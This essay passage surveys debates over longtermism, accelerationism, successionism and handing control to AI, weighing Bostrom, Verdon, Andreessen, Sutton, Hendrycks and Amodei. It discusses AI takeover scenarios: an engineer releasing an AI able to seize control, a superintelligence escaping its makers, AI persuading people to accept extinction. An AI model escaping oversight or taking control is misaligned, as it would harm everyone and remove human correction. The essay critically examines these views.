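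Derek Parfit, a philosopher who influenced many longtermists, compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future lives. According to person-affecting views, however, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these views, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but people who are never conceived don't lose anything, so the 10¹⁶ future lives would not count. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that extinction would then be comparable to other great tragedies, such as poverty and disease, and that preventing it would no longer outweigh everything else.

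Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI could make the future worse without making it empty. If a dictator or a hostile AI ruled a huge population for millions of years, there would be people whose lives went badly. A strict person-affecting view might reject even this, because a different history would have led different couples to have different children, so nobody would be worse off than they would otherwise have been. But the same reasoning would remove most of the case for limiting climate change, whose worst effects will fall on people not yet born, and this is a convincing reason to reject the strict view. Greaves and MacAskill's reply does not restore the calculations about extinction, however, and anyone who relies on it has to believe that a bad regime could last for an extremely long time.

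### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Suppose a donor can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the certain option. But it will almost certainly save nobody, and the thousand people the donor could have saved will die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always prefers such gambles when the prize is large enough.

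Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid. If the donor could either save a thousand people for certain or take a 99% chance of saving a million, most people would take the chance. But if she keeps accepting trades that each cut her chance by 1% and greatly increase the prize, after about 2,750 of them her chance is one in a trillion. To stop before that, she has to refuse some trade no matter how large the prize becomes, which also seems unreasonable. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that theories on which she should refuse lead to other implausible results.

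Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities are not so small. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks. For a single donor giving $10,000, however, the chance falls to one in ten billion, and they admit that this may be a problem.

Small probabilities also affect the estimated size of the future. A one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system with people is enough to produce the estimate of 10¹⁸ lives in the middle column of their table. A reader who thinks an AI catastrophe is quite likely can still object to basing the estimate of what is at stake on such remote possibilities.

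### What nobody can foresee

Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without realising how much science would matter. People today may be missing something just as important.

They first reply that unforeseeable effects often cancel out. A trip to the shops may change who is born centuries later, but it is as likely to help as to harm. Funding AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and they think it is too pessimistic to assume the work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They also suggest that a donor who cannot judge the options should pay for research or save the money until better options appear.

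*On the Prospects of Longtermism* argues that accidental effects are more likely to be bad than good, because harming is easier than helping. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, for example, may have made the company more careful or helped to start a race. For a donor who cannot tell which, a larger future does not strengthen the case for the grant, since it multiplies the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. Greaves and MacAskill list this kind of ignorance among the weakest points in their case for longtermism, along with fanaticism and the cost estimates.

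### Sacrificing the living

Émile Torres, a former longtermist, thinks these sums are dangerous. Torres imagines an altruist choosing between two buttons, one that saves a billion living people from electrocution and one that lowers existential risk by a barely noticeable amount. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, someone who maximises expected lives must press the second button if it lowers the risk by more than one in ten million. Torres concludes that longtermism favours protecting future people even "at the cost of neglecting or harming current-day people". A review of MacAskill's book, quoted in the blog post *Population ethics*, similarly argues that the view would require killing a million people to reduce the probability of extinction by 0.0001%.

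Thorstad's model makes this trade much less tempting. If each century holds ten billion lives and the risk is otherwise 20% per century, the second button is worth a billion lives only if it cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%. But a moral theory should rule out mass murder regardless of any forecast about future risk.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that strong longtermism does not justify atrocities, because rules against them are absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always a less violent way to achieve as much. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the guillotine. But a rule that is only nearly absolute gives way when enough is at stake, so it might give way when 10²⁴ lives are at stake. To exclude that possibility, a longtermist has to make the rule absolute.

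Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Philosophers discuss tiny chances of enormous gains because they regard them as a paradox to solve, and people who work on AI risk generally expect advanced AI within decades rather than giving it a one-in-a-billion chance. Many longtermists also speak of "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan defends this refusal, arguing that someone who calculates that genocide is justified is far more likely to have made a mistake than to be right, but admits that nobody has a principled account of when to refuse.

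Brennan adds that most people already accept some sacrifice for future generations, such as higher petrol prices that hurt poor drivers now for the sake of people whom climate change would harm in a century. Torres has called for slowing or even halting technological innovation, which Brennan thinks would require far greater sacrifice from living people than anything longtermists propose.

This is a good answer to the charge of harming people, since Torres offers little evidence that longtermists have acted on their most extreme examples. It is a weaker answer to the charge of neglect. Brennan points out that large funders such as Open Philanthropy support both present and future people, but a funder that splits its money this way is not fully following strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill's own advice, however, favors the future. They think a graduate who could become either a development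 economist or an AI safety researcher would do more good in expectation by choosing AI safety.

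## Accelerationism: the case for building AI faster

Unlike most longtermists, who put safety ahead of speed, accelerationists want AI as soon as possible, and many of them think the campaign to slow it down is more dangerous than the technology. Their movement took its name from a much darker theory of capitalism, whose best-known proponent did not expect progress to benefit people.

### Nick Land and the left

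In 1972 the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari suggested that revolutionaries should push the world market further rather than withdraw from it, to "accelerate the process". Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, developed the idea in the 1990s. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he contrasts a thermostat, which corrects changes in temperature to keep a room stable, with capitalism, in which industry and trade stimulate each other and keep speeding up. Land thinks this feedback loop has no purpose beyond its own growth, and calls mankind its "temporary host, not its master".

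Nick Land wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". D'Ancona's *Nick Land the dark magus of AI* quotes this as a prediction about the coming technological revolution, but Land did not mean it as a warning. In *The no-human future* (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê argues that Land always wanted to attack human narcissism, and came to see artificial superintelligence as a better way to do so than any revolution. Land later became a leading figure in the "neo-reactionary" right, which rejects democracy.

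The name came from a critic, the theorist Benjamin Noys, who used it in 2010 for thinkers who wanted to make capitalism more extreme. As *A Marxist heresy?* recounts, some writers on the left then adopted it. Williams and Srnicek, in *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), called for "an alternative modernity that neoliberalism is inherently unable to generate". They wanted to keep the technology but get rid of capitalism. Land replied that this was impossible, because capital is whatever drives acceleration. But governments have also driven rapid technical change, as in the American space programme. If that counts as capital too, Land's claim is true only by definition.

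White supremacist terrorists have since used the word "accelerationism" for their hope of starting a race war. They share little except the name with Land or Silicon Valley's accelerationists.

### Effective accelerationism and the manifesto

In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a name that mocks effective altruism. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), the movement's founding text, credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. But Verdon thinks its growth is good, because it spreads intelligence and consciousness through the universe. He does not think this intelligence has to be human, writing that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological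 substrate". Some accelerationists would welcome AI as humanity's replacement.

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account, treats the movement as a reaction to a loss of nerve in the technology industry. In March 2023, more than a thousand people, many of them AI researchers and executives, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The founders of e/acc thought it strange that technologists were so afraid of their own work. They say they do not oppose alignment research, which one of them calls "reliability engineering", but they do not want fear to be the main guide to innovation.

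Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, brought these ideas to a much larger audience. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) lists Land and Beff Jezos among his "patron saints" but disagrees with both about humanity's place. He borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but insists that it "works for us", and he imagines 50 billion people living in abundance. He replaces almost all of the physics with economics, including the claim that properly free markets guarantee high employment however good technology becomes.

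That claim relies on comparative advantage. Even someone who is better than everyone else at every task gains by hiring others for some of them, because their own time is limited. The principle is sound, but it doesn't determine the wage. If a company can run as many copies of an AI worker as it likes for a dollar an hour each, nobody will pay a person much more than a dollar for the same work. Andreessen could answer that prices would fall too, but that would help only people with some income.

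### The will of the universe

Verdon's own argument starts from the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who studies how matter behaves when an outside source, such as sunlight, keeps supplying it with energy. England builds on a theorem that compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward)/P(backward) = e^(*S*/*k*)

Here *S* is the entropy the process produces, roughly the energy it scatters as heat divided by the temperature, and *k* is a constant of nature. If *S* is 10*k*, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Changes that scatter a lot of energy are therefore very hard to undo, so they may accumulate in matter. England suggested that this accumulation, which he calls dissipative adaptation, could help explain how lifelike structures arise from lifeless matter.

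Verdon goes much further, saying the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. He sees evolution, intelligence and capitalism as examples of this tendency, and concludes that people should follow "the will of the universe" by furthering it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies this principle as the core of e/acc.

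The physics does not support a claim this strong. The theorem compares a process with its own reverse, not with every other process that could have occurred. What happens also depends on how easily matter can get from one arrangement to another. A sheet of paper, for example, would scatter a lot of energy by burning, but it can lie on a desk for a century without catching fire. England's equations do not imply that unregulated markets will outlast regulated ones.

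Even if the tendency were real, that would not be a reason to promote it. A reader of Verdon's text illustrated this with an imaginary doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients to return to the soil. Death and decay are at least as natural as growth. And if the universe were certain to produce greater civilisations, nobody would need to promote them.

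Verdon also makes a more modest version of the argument, which is stronger. He says that a civilisation that tries to stand still will fail because it cannot adapt when conditions change. This gives people a reason to value growth for their own benefit, but not to maximise its speed, since a civilisation can also fail by changing faster than it can correct its mistakes.

Verdon's case also depends on the successful minds of the future being conscious, because otherwise nobody would enjoy the civilisation they built. He is not worried about this, because he thinks unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* identifies this claim as a central point of disagreement. Verdon offers little evidence for the claim, and his own theory suggests a counterexample. He regards corporations as a kind of organism, and they compete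 very well although hardly anyone thinks they are conscious.

### The cost of delay

The argument that delaying AI leads to deaths is far stronger, and does not depend on cosmology. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

Transhumanists face the same trade-off between these deaths and the risk of extinction. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If AI could prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would be worth it only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). How hard that is to achieve depends on how high the risk is to begin with.

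| Risk of extinction without the delay | Share of the risk that a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | More than all of it |
| 1% | 75% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 20% | About 4% |

If these are the only considerations, someone who thinks the risk is below 0.75% should therefore oppose even a one-year delay, while someone who puts it at 20% should accept a one-year delay that helps only a little. The calculation leaves out future people, whose interests justified a delay of millions of years in Bostrom's earlier work.

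Several of the inputs are doubtful. AI would not prevent every death, since many people die of causes we already know how to prevent because they cannot afford bed nets or cheap medicines. If AI prevented half of all deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.375 points. Slow clinical trials make less difference than one might expect, because even if cures took ten years to reach patients, a one-year delay in AI would still delay them by a year.

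The calculation also counts every death equally. Most people who die in a normal year are old, while extinction would kill children too. If each person saved by AI lived ten more years, and extinction took forty years from the average person, the threshold would drop to about 0.19 points. Counting deaths equally makes sense only if AI stops ageing, so that an 80-year-old has as much to gain as a child.

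The least certain input is how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. The delay could remove much of the risk if researchers learned during that year how to test a system for hidden aims. If only the careful companies stopped, it might remove none of the risk, or let a less careful rival take the lead.

None of this makes delay murder. By the same standard, launching a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone would be the murder of 400 million people in expectation. Fortune (2023) raised a similar objection, asking about the lives AI might end and whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI down in medicine. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man. That charge is weaker now that there are prominent calls to slow down the most capable general systems, which might also be the best at medical research.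 But work on specialised medical AI could continue during such a slowdown, and any deaths it prevented would not count among those caused by the delay.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the most careful version of this argument. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive today. Without superintelligence, he supposes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, they could keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live for about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

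(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, the limit is 33%.

These figures compare launching now with never launching, but waiting is also an option. Bostrom therefore supposes that safety research reduces the risk by some percentage each year, and calculates when the benefit of further delay stops outweighing the deaths in the meantime. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is only about eight months with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. With a 50% risk it is 9.4 years. If safety research makes no progress, waiting has no benefit, so in the model it is best to launch immediately even at a risk of 95%.

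One assumption makes the short delays look better than they should. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. That would be about 200 million deaths annually, but his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The true rate is about 0.75%, because most people alive are young and will die much later. His formula says to launch once the risk has fallen to

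(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the death rate before launch, *m*₁ is the rate after it (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety improves. If safety improves by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105. A death rate of 2.5% gives a launch when the risk is 18.6%, whereas the true rate gives about 6%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the wait is then roughly eleven years rather than eight months, or slightly less because people now alive are getting older. The basic argument survives, since a launch at a risk of 5% would still be immediate, but the case for hurrying at higher risks is much weaker than the published table suggests.

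Bostrom would move quickly until the technology exists and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before full use, because researchers can learn most about safety when they have the system to study. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and the possible pause means he is not an accelerationist in Andreessen's sense. He also points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait than the comfortable and healthy, so a society that gives priority to the worst off has a reason to hurry.

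In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds the paper appalling. He objects that it ignores future generations and treats people as if they cared only about their own wellbeing. Most people, he argues, would think it mad to accept a large chance of everyone dying in exchange for a very long life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom does not mention consent. In the forum discussion, another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

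Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this perspective as the whole truth, and that a patient can use an analysis of the odds and still make the final decision. That is reasonable for a philosopher examining one moral view among several. But unlike a patient who refuses surgery and risks only his own life, a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including people who would have refused.

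### The fear of a world government

Accelerationists also argue that controlling AI would be more dangerous than AI itself. Andreessen draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner can gather it. Beff Jezos adds that a hierarchy has no protection against corruption at the top, and that regulators slow progress by suppressing variety. To support the second claim, he cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that average fitness improves faster when fitness varies more.

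The same thing happens in business. If half the firms in an industry grow by 10% a year and half don't grow, the average growth rate starts at 5% and rises by about a quarter of a percentage point in the first year, as the faster-growing firms become a larger part of the industry. If every firm grew by 5%, the average would stay at 5%. This is a good reason to let many companies experiment. But selection improves things only if someone survives the failures, and people who worry about extinction fear a failure that would kill everyone.

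The investor Peter Thiel gave the argument a religious form in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, recordings of which reached the press. He suggested that the Antichrist, the last tyrant of Christian prophecy, would now take power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Fear of nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI would lead people to accept a world government that promised peace and safety. Thiel expected the Antichrist to be someone who wanted to stop science, rather than the evil scientist an earlier age might have imagined, and named Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples. He did not dismiss the danger of Armageddon, and wanted a path that avoided both it and the Antichrist.

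The argument does not depend on the theology. Any advanced country might build a dangerous AI, so a ban has to cover all of them. An authority strong enough to enforce the ban would have no rivals, and people could not escape it by moving abroad. If that authority became a tyranny, it might last for ever. Longtermists already count such a regime as an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could go wrong.

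The weak step in Thiel's argument is from enforcing a single ban to ruling the world. International inspectors have monitored nuclear sites for decades without becoming a government. The most advanced AI currently needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide. If dangerous systems could one day run on home computers, enforcement might require watching everyone, and Thiel's fear would be much more reasonable.

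Some pauses also require no new authority. In Bostrom's preferred example, a company that is ahead of its rivals uses its lead to do extra safety work, and the pause ends by itself when they catch up. But this pause may last only a few months.

A race does not guarantee that power will stay dispersed either. If AI can rapidly improve itself, the winner could end up with more power than any government has ever had. Andreessen trusts markets to prevent monopolies, but markets need time to do this, and an intelligence explosion might not allow it. Thiel's position is also awkward because he co-founded Palantir, whose data-analysis software governments use for intelligence and policing. Critics say it is the kind of tool that the world government he fears would want.

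### Buterin's defensive alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, fears concentrated power but also puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at roughly 10%. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he agreed with Andreessen about most technology but thought AI was different. He proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". He argued that society should speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, rather than speeding everything up or slowing everything down.

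Clean indoor air is a good example. Suppose each person infected with a new virus passes it to three others. If air filters and ultraviolet lamps prevent 70% of infections, each person infects only 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out. This works whether the virus came from an animal or a terrorist made it with AI, and nobody has to monitor every laboratory. Buterin also favours software that mathematicians can prove secure, and tools that help the public identify false claims without a central censor.

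Critics point out that many technologies help both attackers and defenders. An AI system that finds flaws in software lets a bank repair them and a thief exploit them, so the outcome depends on who uses it first and how quickly others install the repairs. Markets also tend to provide too little defence. A company that filters the air in its offices protects people who never pay for it, so somebody has to choose which defences to subsidise, and accelerationists distrust such choices.

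The most serious objection is that fitting out the world's buildings would take years, and even then air filters would not stop a superintelligence that can think of an attack nobody prepared for. Buterin largely conceded this in a second essay in January 2025. He wrote that if superintelligence might be only a few years away, people must slow down harmful technology as well as accelerate the good kind. If weaker measures such as legal liability failed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI computers would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running.

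This brings back some of the central control he wanted to avoid. His safeguard is that the bodies could only approve all the machines or none, so they could not use the switch to favour a friend or punish an enemy. It is a clever answer to the fear of tyranny, but it also rules out any exception, such as one for a hospital.

### The movement by late 2026

E/acc was most visible as an online movement in 2023, when investors put the label in their social media profiles. Its supporters then moved into politics. *The no-human future* says that technology figures close to e/acc strongly backed Donald Trump in 2024, and that their donations and memes helped return him to office. He then announced Stargate, a project by OpenAI and other companies to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029. But these donors also had interests in cryptocurrency, taxes and merger rules, so their support for Trump is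 weak evidence that philosophy motivated them.

In August 2025 Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who oppose strict AI rules. In January 2026 the firm republished *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode about the manifesto. Verdon now runs Extropic, which designs chips that use random thermal noise to run AI and should use much less energy. His thermodynamic ideas have lasted better in his engineering than in politics, where advocates of speed usually cite jobs and competition with China.

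The word "accelerationism" has become harder to define. Early in 2026, Häggström accused both Bostrom and Dario Amodei of it, Amodei because he had described the dangers of AI at length and still insisted on pressing ahead, though by September Amodei was asking for a slower pace.

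## Should AI replace humanity? Successionism and its humanist critics

Accelerationists want AI soon but disagree about who should be in charge once it arrives. Successionists think it could be good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, even if people die out. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named the view, but the view is older. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec was already calling intelligent machines our "mind children", and *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes his description of them as "ourselves in more potent form".

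Successionism differs from transhumanism because it does not require any existing person to survive, whereas a transhumanist who uploads her mind hopes to survive the process. Torres also distinguishes people who want posthumans to replace ordinary humans from those who think the two could coexist. Torres doubts that coexistence would last, since humans would use resources without being useful to anyone. That may be too pessimistic, because people protect many animals that are of no use to them. But people have also driven many species to extinction, and humans would have no way to make posthumans treat them well.

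Successionists are not indifferent to extinction either. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which the teacher Les U. Knight founded in 1991, asks people to stop having children for the Earth's sake. Bakewell, in *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism*, calls this outlook a form of anti-humanism and detects "an old-fashioned sense of sin" in it. Knight's movement does not seek a successor to humanity, whereas a consistent successionist would consider it a catastrophe if an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow, because nobody would be left to carry on.

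People can also predict that AI will replace humanity and hate the idea, whereas successionists think the replacement would be good. They often conflate the prediction with the value judgment. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton as saying that succession is inevitable and that "we should not resist". But if succession is inevitable, resistance can't stop it and so does no harm.

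### Page, Sutton and Faggella

The best-known dispute over successionism began as a private argument in 2015, when, as Vox recounts, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. Page has not publicly given his account. The story comes from Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the argument. The line usually attributed to Page, that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step", is Tegmark's summary of Page's position. Musk has cited the quarrel as one reason he helped found OpenAI later that year.

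Musk now sounds closer to Page. In October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Teslo thinks Musk has accepted the possibility. The post suggests such a view but doesn't establish it, because Musk did not say what should happen to humans afterwards.

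Sutton has been much more explicit. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning. When an interviewer asked him about AI causing human extinction, he said it would be OK if humanity were really holding the universe back from being as good as it could be. He compares AI to children, whom parents guide but do not control for ever. The comparison supports letting AI become independent but not letting it kill anyone, since parents who accept that their children will make their own decisions have not agreed to be killed by them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, said in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that Page and Sutton want to play dice with humanity's future. He thinks it should be a crime to build AI that could overpower people and is designed to have its own self-interest.

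Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to organise the successionist movement. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asks why we should insist on the torch if AI could carry the flame further and feel kinds of bliss that people cannot imagine. He made this argument in September 2025 at the "Worthy Successor" symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, where former congressman Brad Carson was one of the few who wanted AI to remain a tool. The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel met people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her that humans need not survive, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

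Samuel concludes that successionism is not a fringe view, but an invitation-only event for people interested in replacing humanity cannot show that, however well connected the guests were. Teslo has also heard people in San Francisco say that everyone could disappear if something better took our place, but thinks the view is uncommon there.

### The argument

The case for succession has three main premises:

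1. What matters morally is minds and how their lives go, whatever species they belong to.
2. AI minds could have far better lives than people, and there could be far more of them.
3. A world that contains more of what matters is better, no matter who has it.

If all three are true, a world of AIs without people could be better than any human world. Many people already accept something like the first premise when they say an animal's pain matters. The second is speculative but not absurd, since a company can copy a program in seconds, and a computer does not need food or sleep. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) for minds that get much more wellbeing than people do from the same resources.

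The argument does not require humanity to disappear. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. On a utilitarian view, this is at least 99.99% as good as giving the machines everything. It could still be generous to humans, whose share would be a billion stars if the resources were the 10¹³ stars of the local supercluster. Eliminating humanity as well would be a catastrophe, and it would add at most the remaining 0.01% of the value.

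Successionists also have little reason to hurry. In Bostrom's earlier calculation, a year's delay in settling the stars reduced the future's value by about a billionth. Waiting a thousand years to find out whether machines are conscious, and whether people want them as heirs, would therefore reduce it by about a millionth. Even a small chance of learning that the plan was a mistake would justify the wait.

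### A painless replacement

Suppose everyone on Earth dies painlessly one night, and by morning the same number of machines have taken over, each with ten times the wellbeing of the person it replaced. A strict utilitarian and someone who also believes in individual rights would judge four versions of this story differently.

| Are the machines conscious? | Did everyone consent? | Strict utilitarian | Believer in rights |
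|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An improvement | Permissible, though perhaps a great loss |
| Yes | No | An improvement | Mass murder |
| No | Yes | The end of all human value | A tragic mistake |
| No | No | The end of all human value | Mass murder for nothing |

The utilitarian's verdict depends only on how happy the machines are. Utilitarians normally care about consent because people suffer when they fear death or lose relatives, but in this story nobody has time to be afraid or survives to grieve. This is a serious problem for the theory, because most people think the second case is among the worst crimes imaginable, for a reason that has nothing to do with the machines' happiness.

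If the machines are not conscious, factories still run and computers still exchange messages, but nobody is there to enjoy the world. It would be hard to tell this case from one in which the machines are conscious and happy. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about joy and pain, so they could describe a wonderful life whether or not they felt anything, which makes their own reports weak evidence of consciousness.

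Someone who maximises expected value could favour replacing humanity even if the machines probably aren't conscious. If each person were replaced by one machine with ten times their wellbeing, the expected value would be higher whenever the chance that the machines are conscious was above 10%. With a million such machines for each person, any chance above one in ten million would be enough. Longtermists are troubled by the same fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of a huge gain outweighs a certain loss, but here the certain loss is everyone alive.

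Consent to human extinction is hard to get. A majority vote would not make it right to kill the minority, so everybody would have to agree, and small children cannot. Kulveit adds that machines may become better at persuasion without becoming any wiser about morality. Even a unanimous vote for extinction would mean very little if machines had talked everyone into it. Some people have already become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and campaigned for its rights.

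The most defensible version of succession involves no killing. Over several centuries, people come to regard AIs as their descendants, have fewer and fewer children, and die of old age. Since no one's life is cut short, critics who think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody would struggle to say what is wrong with it. Kulveit accepts that a future humanity might make such a choice, but thinks people today are in no position to make it for everyone who comes after them, because we understand consciousness and value poorly and extinction cannot be undone.

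### Hendrycks and the utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks the people building AI may decide for everyone else whether it should replace humanity. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), he argues that utilitarians in AI companies are more dangerous than accelerationists because more of them are in leadership and they sound kinder.

Hendrycks asks readers to imagine that the public votes to limit AI's power and keep people in charge for good. A utilitarian engineer at an AI company might believe that the AIs would govern better and that the vote would prevent an immense amount of future happiness. She might then release an AI capable of taking control, knowing it could lead to human extinction. Hendrycks calls this an insider threat, though he does not claim that such employees want humanity to die. He thinks the government should block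 their influence once AI can do most AI research and the companies therefore depend less on particular people.

The scenario is coherent, but there is little evidence that many employees would act this way. Hendrycks says that a large fraction of people in AI development are utilitarians or lean heavily that way, but he cites no survey. His only numbers are estimates based on Critch's impressions. Critch thinks about 10% of AI professionals would accept extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. The 10% aren't necessarily utilitarians, since people can think AI will be morally superior for other reasons.

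Much of the remaining evidence shows only that Anthropic's leaders have personal ties to effective altruism, such as marriages and shared houses. The most striking quotations come from Matthew Adelstein and Tom Davidson, who have both worked at Forethought, a research group outside the companies. Davidson wrote that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover, but, as Hendrycks acknowledges, he was comparing AI with a single human dictator.

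Better evidence of how many people hold successionist views may be hard to get. Michael Druggan lost his job at xAI after posting such views, which gives others who share them a reason to keep quiet. The writer David A. Price, whose essay Landymore describes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, calls people in this camp "cheerful apocalyptics". An anonymous survey of employees at AI companies would help to count them.

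Effective altruists who discussed Hendrycks's essay online objected that their movement is almost obsessively concerned with preventing extinction. They added that a utilitarian has reasons to keep humans in control, because AIs may have no wellbeing, may suffer, or may build a bad future. One participant defended impartiality by arguing that an unwelcome conclusion does not refute the principle, since slave owners would also have disliked where it led. Another admitted that some effective altruists sometimes think as Hendrycks describes.

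Their best reply is that even a successionist needs alignment. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would pursue whatever goals its training happened to give it, and there is no reason to expect those goals to include human or artificial happiness. A utilitarian who released such a system in the hope of a blissful future would be making a terrible bet by her own standards. This does not fully answer Hendrycks, though, because his imaginary engineer believes that her AI is aligned, and people who want something very much tend to overrate their evidence for it.

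Hendrycks's remedy also has problems. A government that screened employees for their moral philosophy would have to decide which beliefs were dangerous, and a determined person could lie. A rule that nobody may act alone to release or copy a powerful model would guard equally well against utilitarians, spies and thieves. Hendrycks offers "Eigenism" as an alternative to utilitarianism. It holds that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This explains why parents put their own children first. But many people feel more connected to those of their own nation or race, and critics ask why the theory does not justify favoring them too.

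### Handing over control

"Handoverism", a milder idea with many more supporters, holds that humanity should survive but let AI decide its future. Teslo discusses an essay by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. She asks how anyone could establish that, and how the rest of humanity would give its consent. According to Williams, Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but this is a newcomer's guess, since she had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote her essay.

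The idea became a public quarrel in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. An old company slide had described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Dario Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, such as his statement in February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

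The remark and the denial are compatible. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) explains that Amodei distinguishes between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Letting a computer drive doesn't take away anyone's political rights, but delegating enough tasks can amount to letting AI govern. If a minister uses AI to draft each law, predict its effects and run the department that enforces it, she may still have the power to reject a law but no good reason to do so.

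In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. But he argues that neither Anthropic nor its rivals have a stable plan for keeping people in charge of machines smarter than they are, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Competition strengthens his argument, because a company or country that overruled a machine's better advice would lose ground to one that followed it. People could therefore give up control gradually, through decisions that were each sensible.

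### Humanist and religious answers

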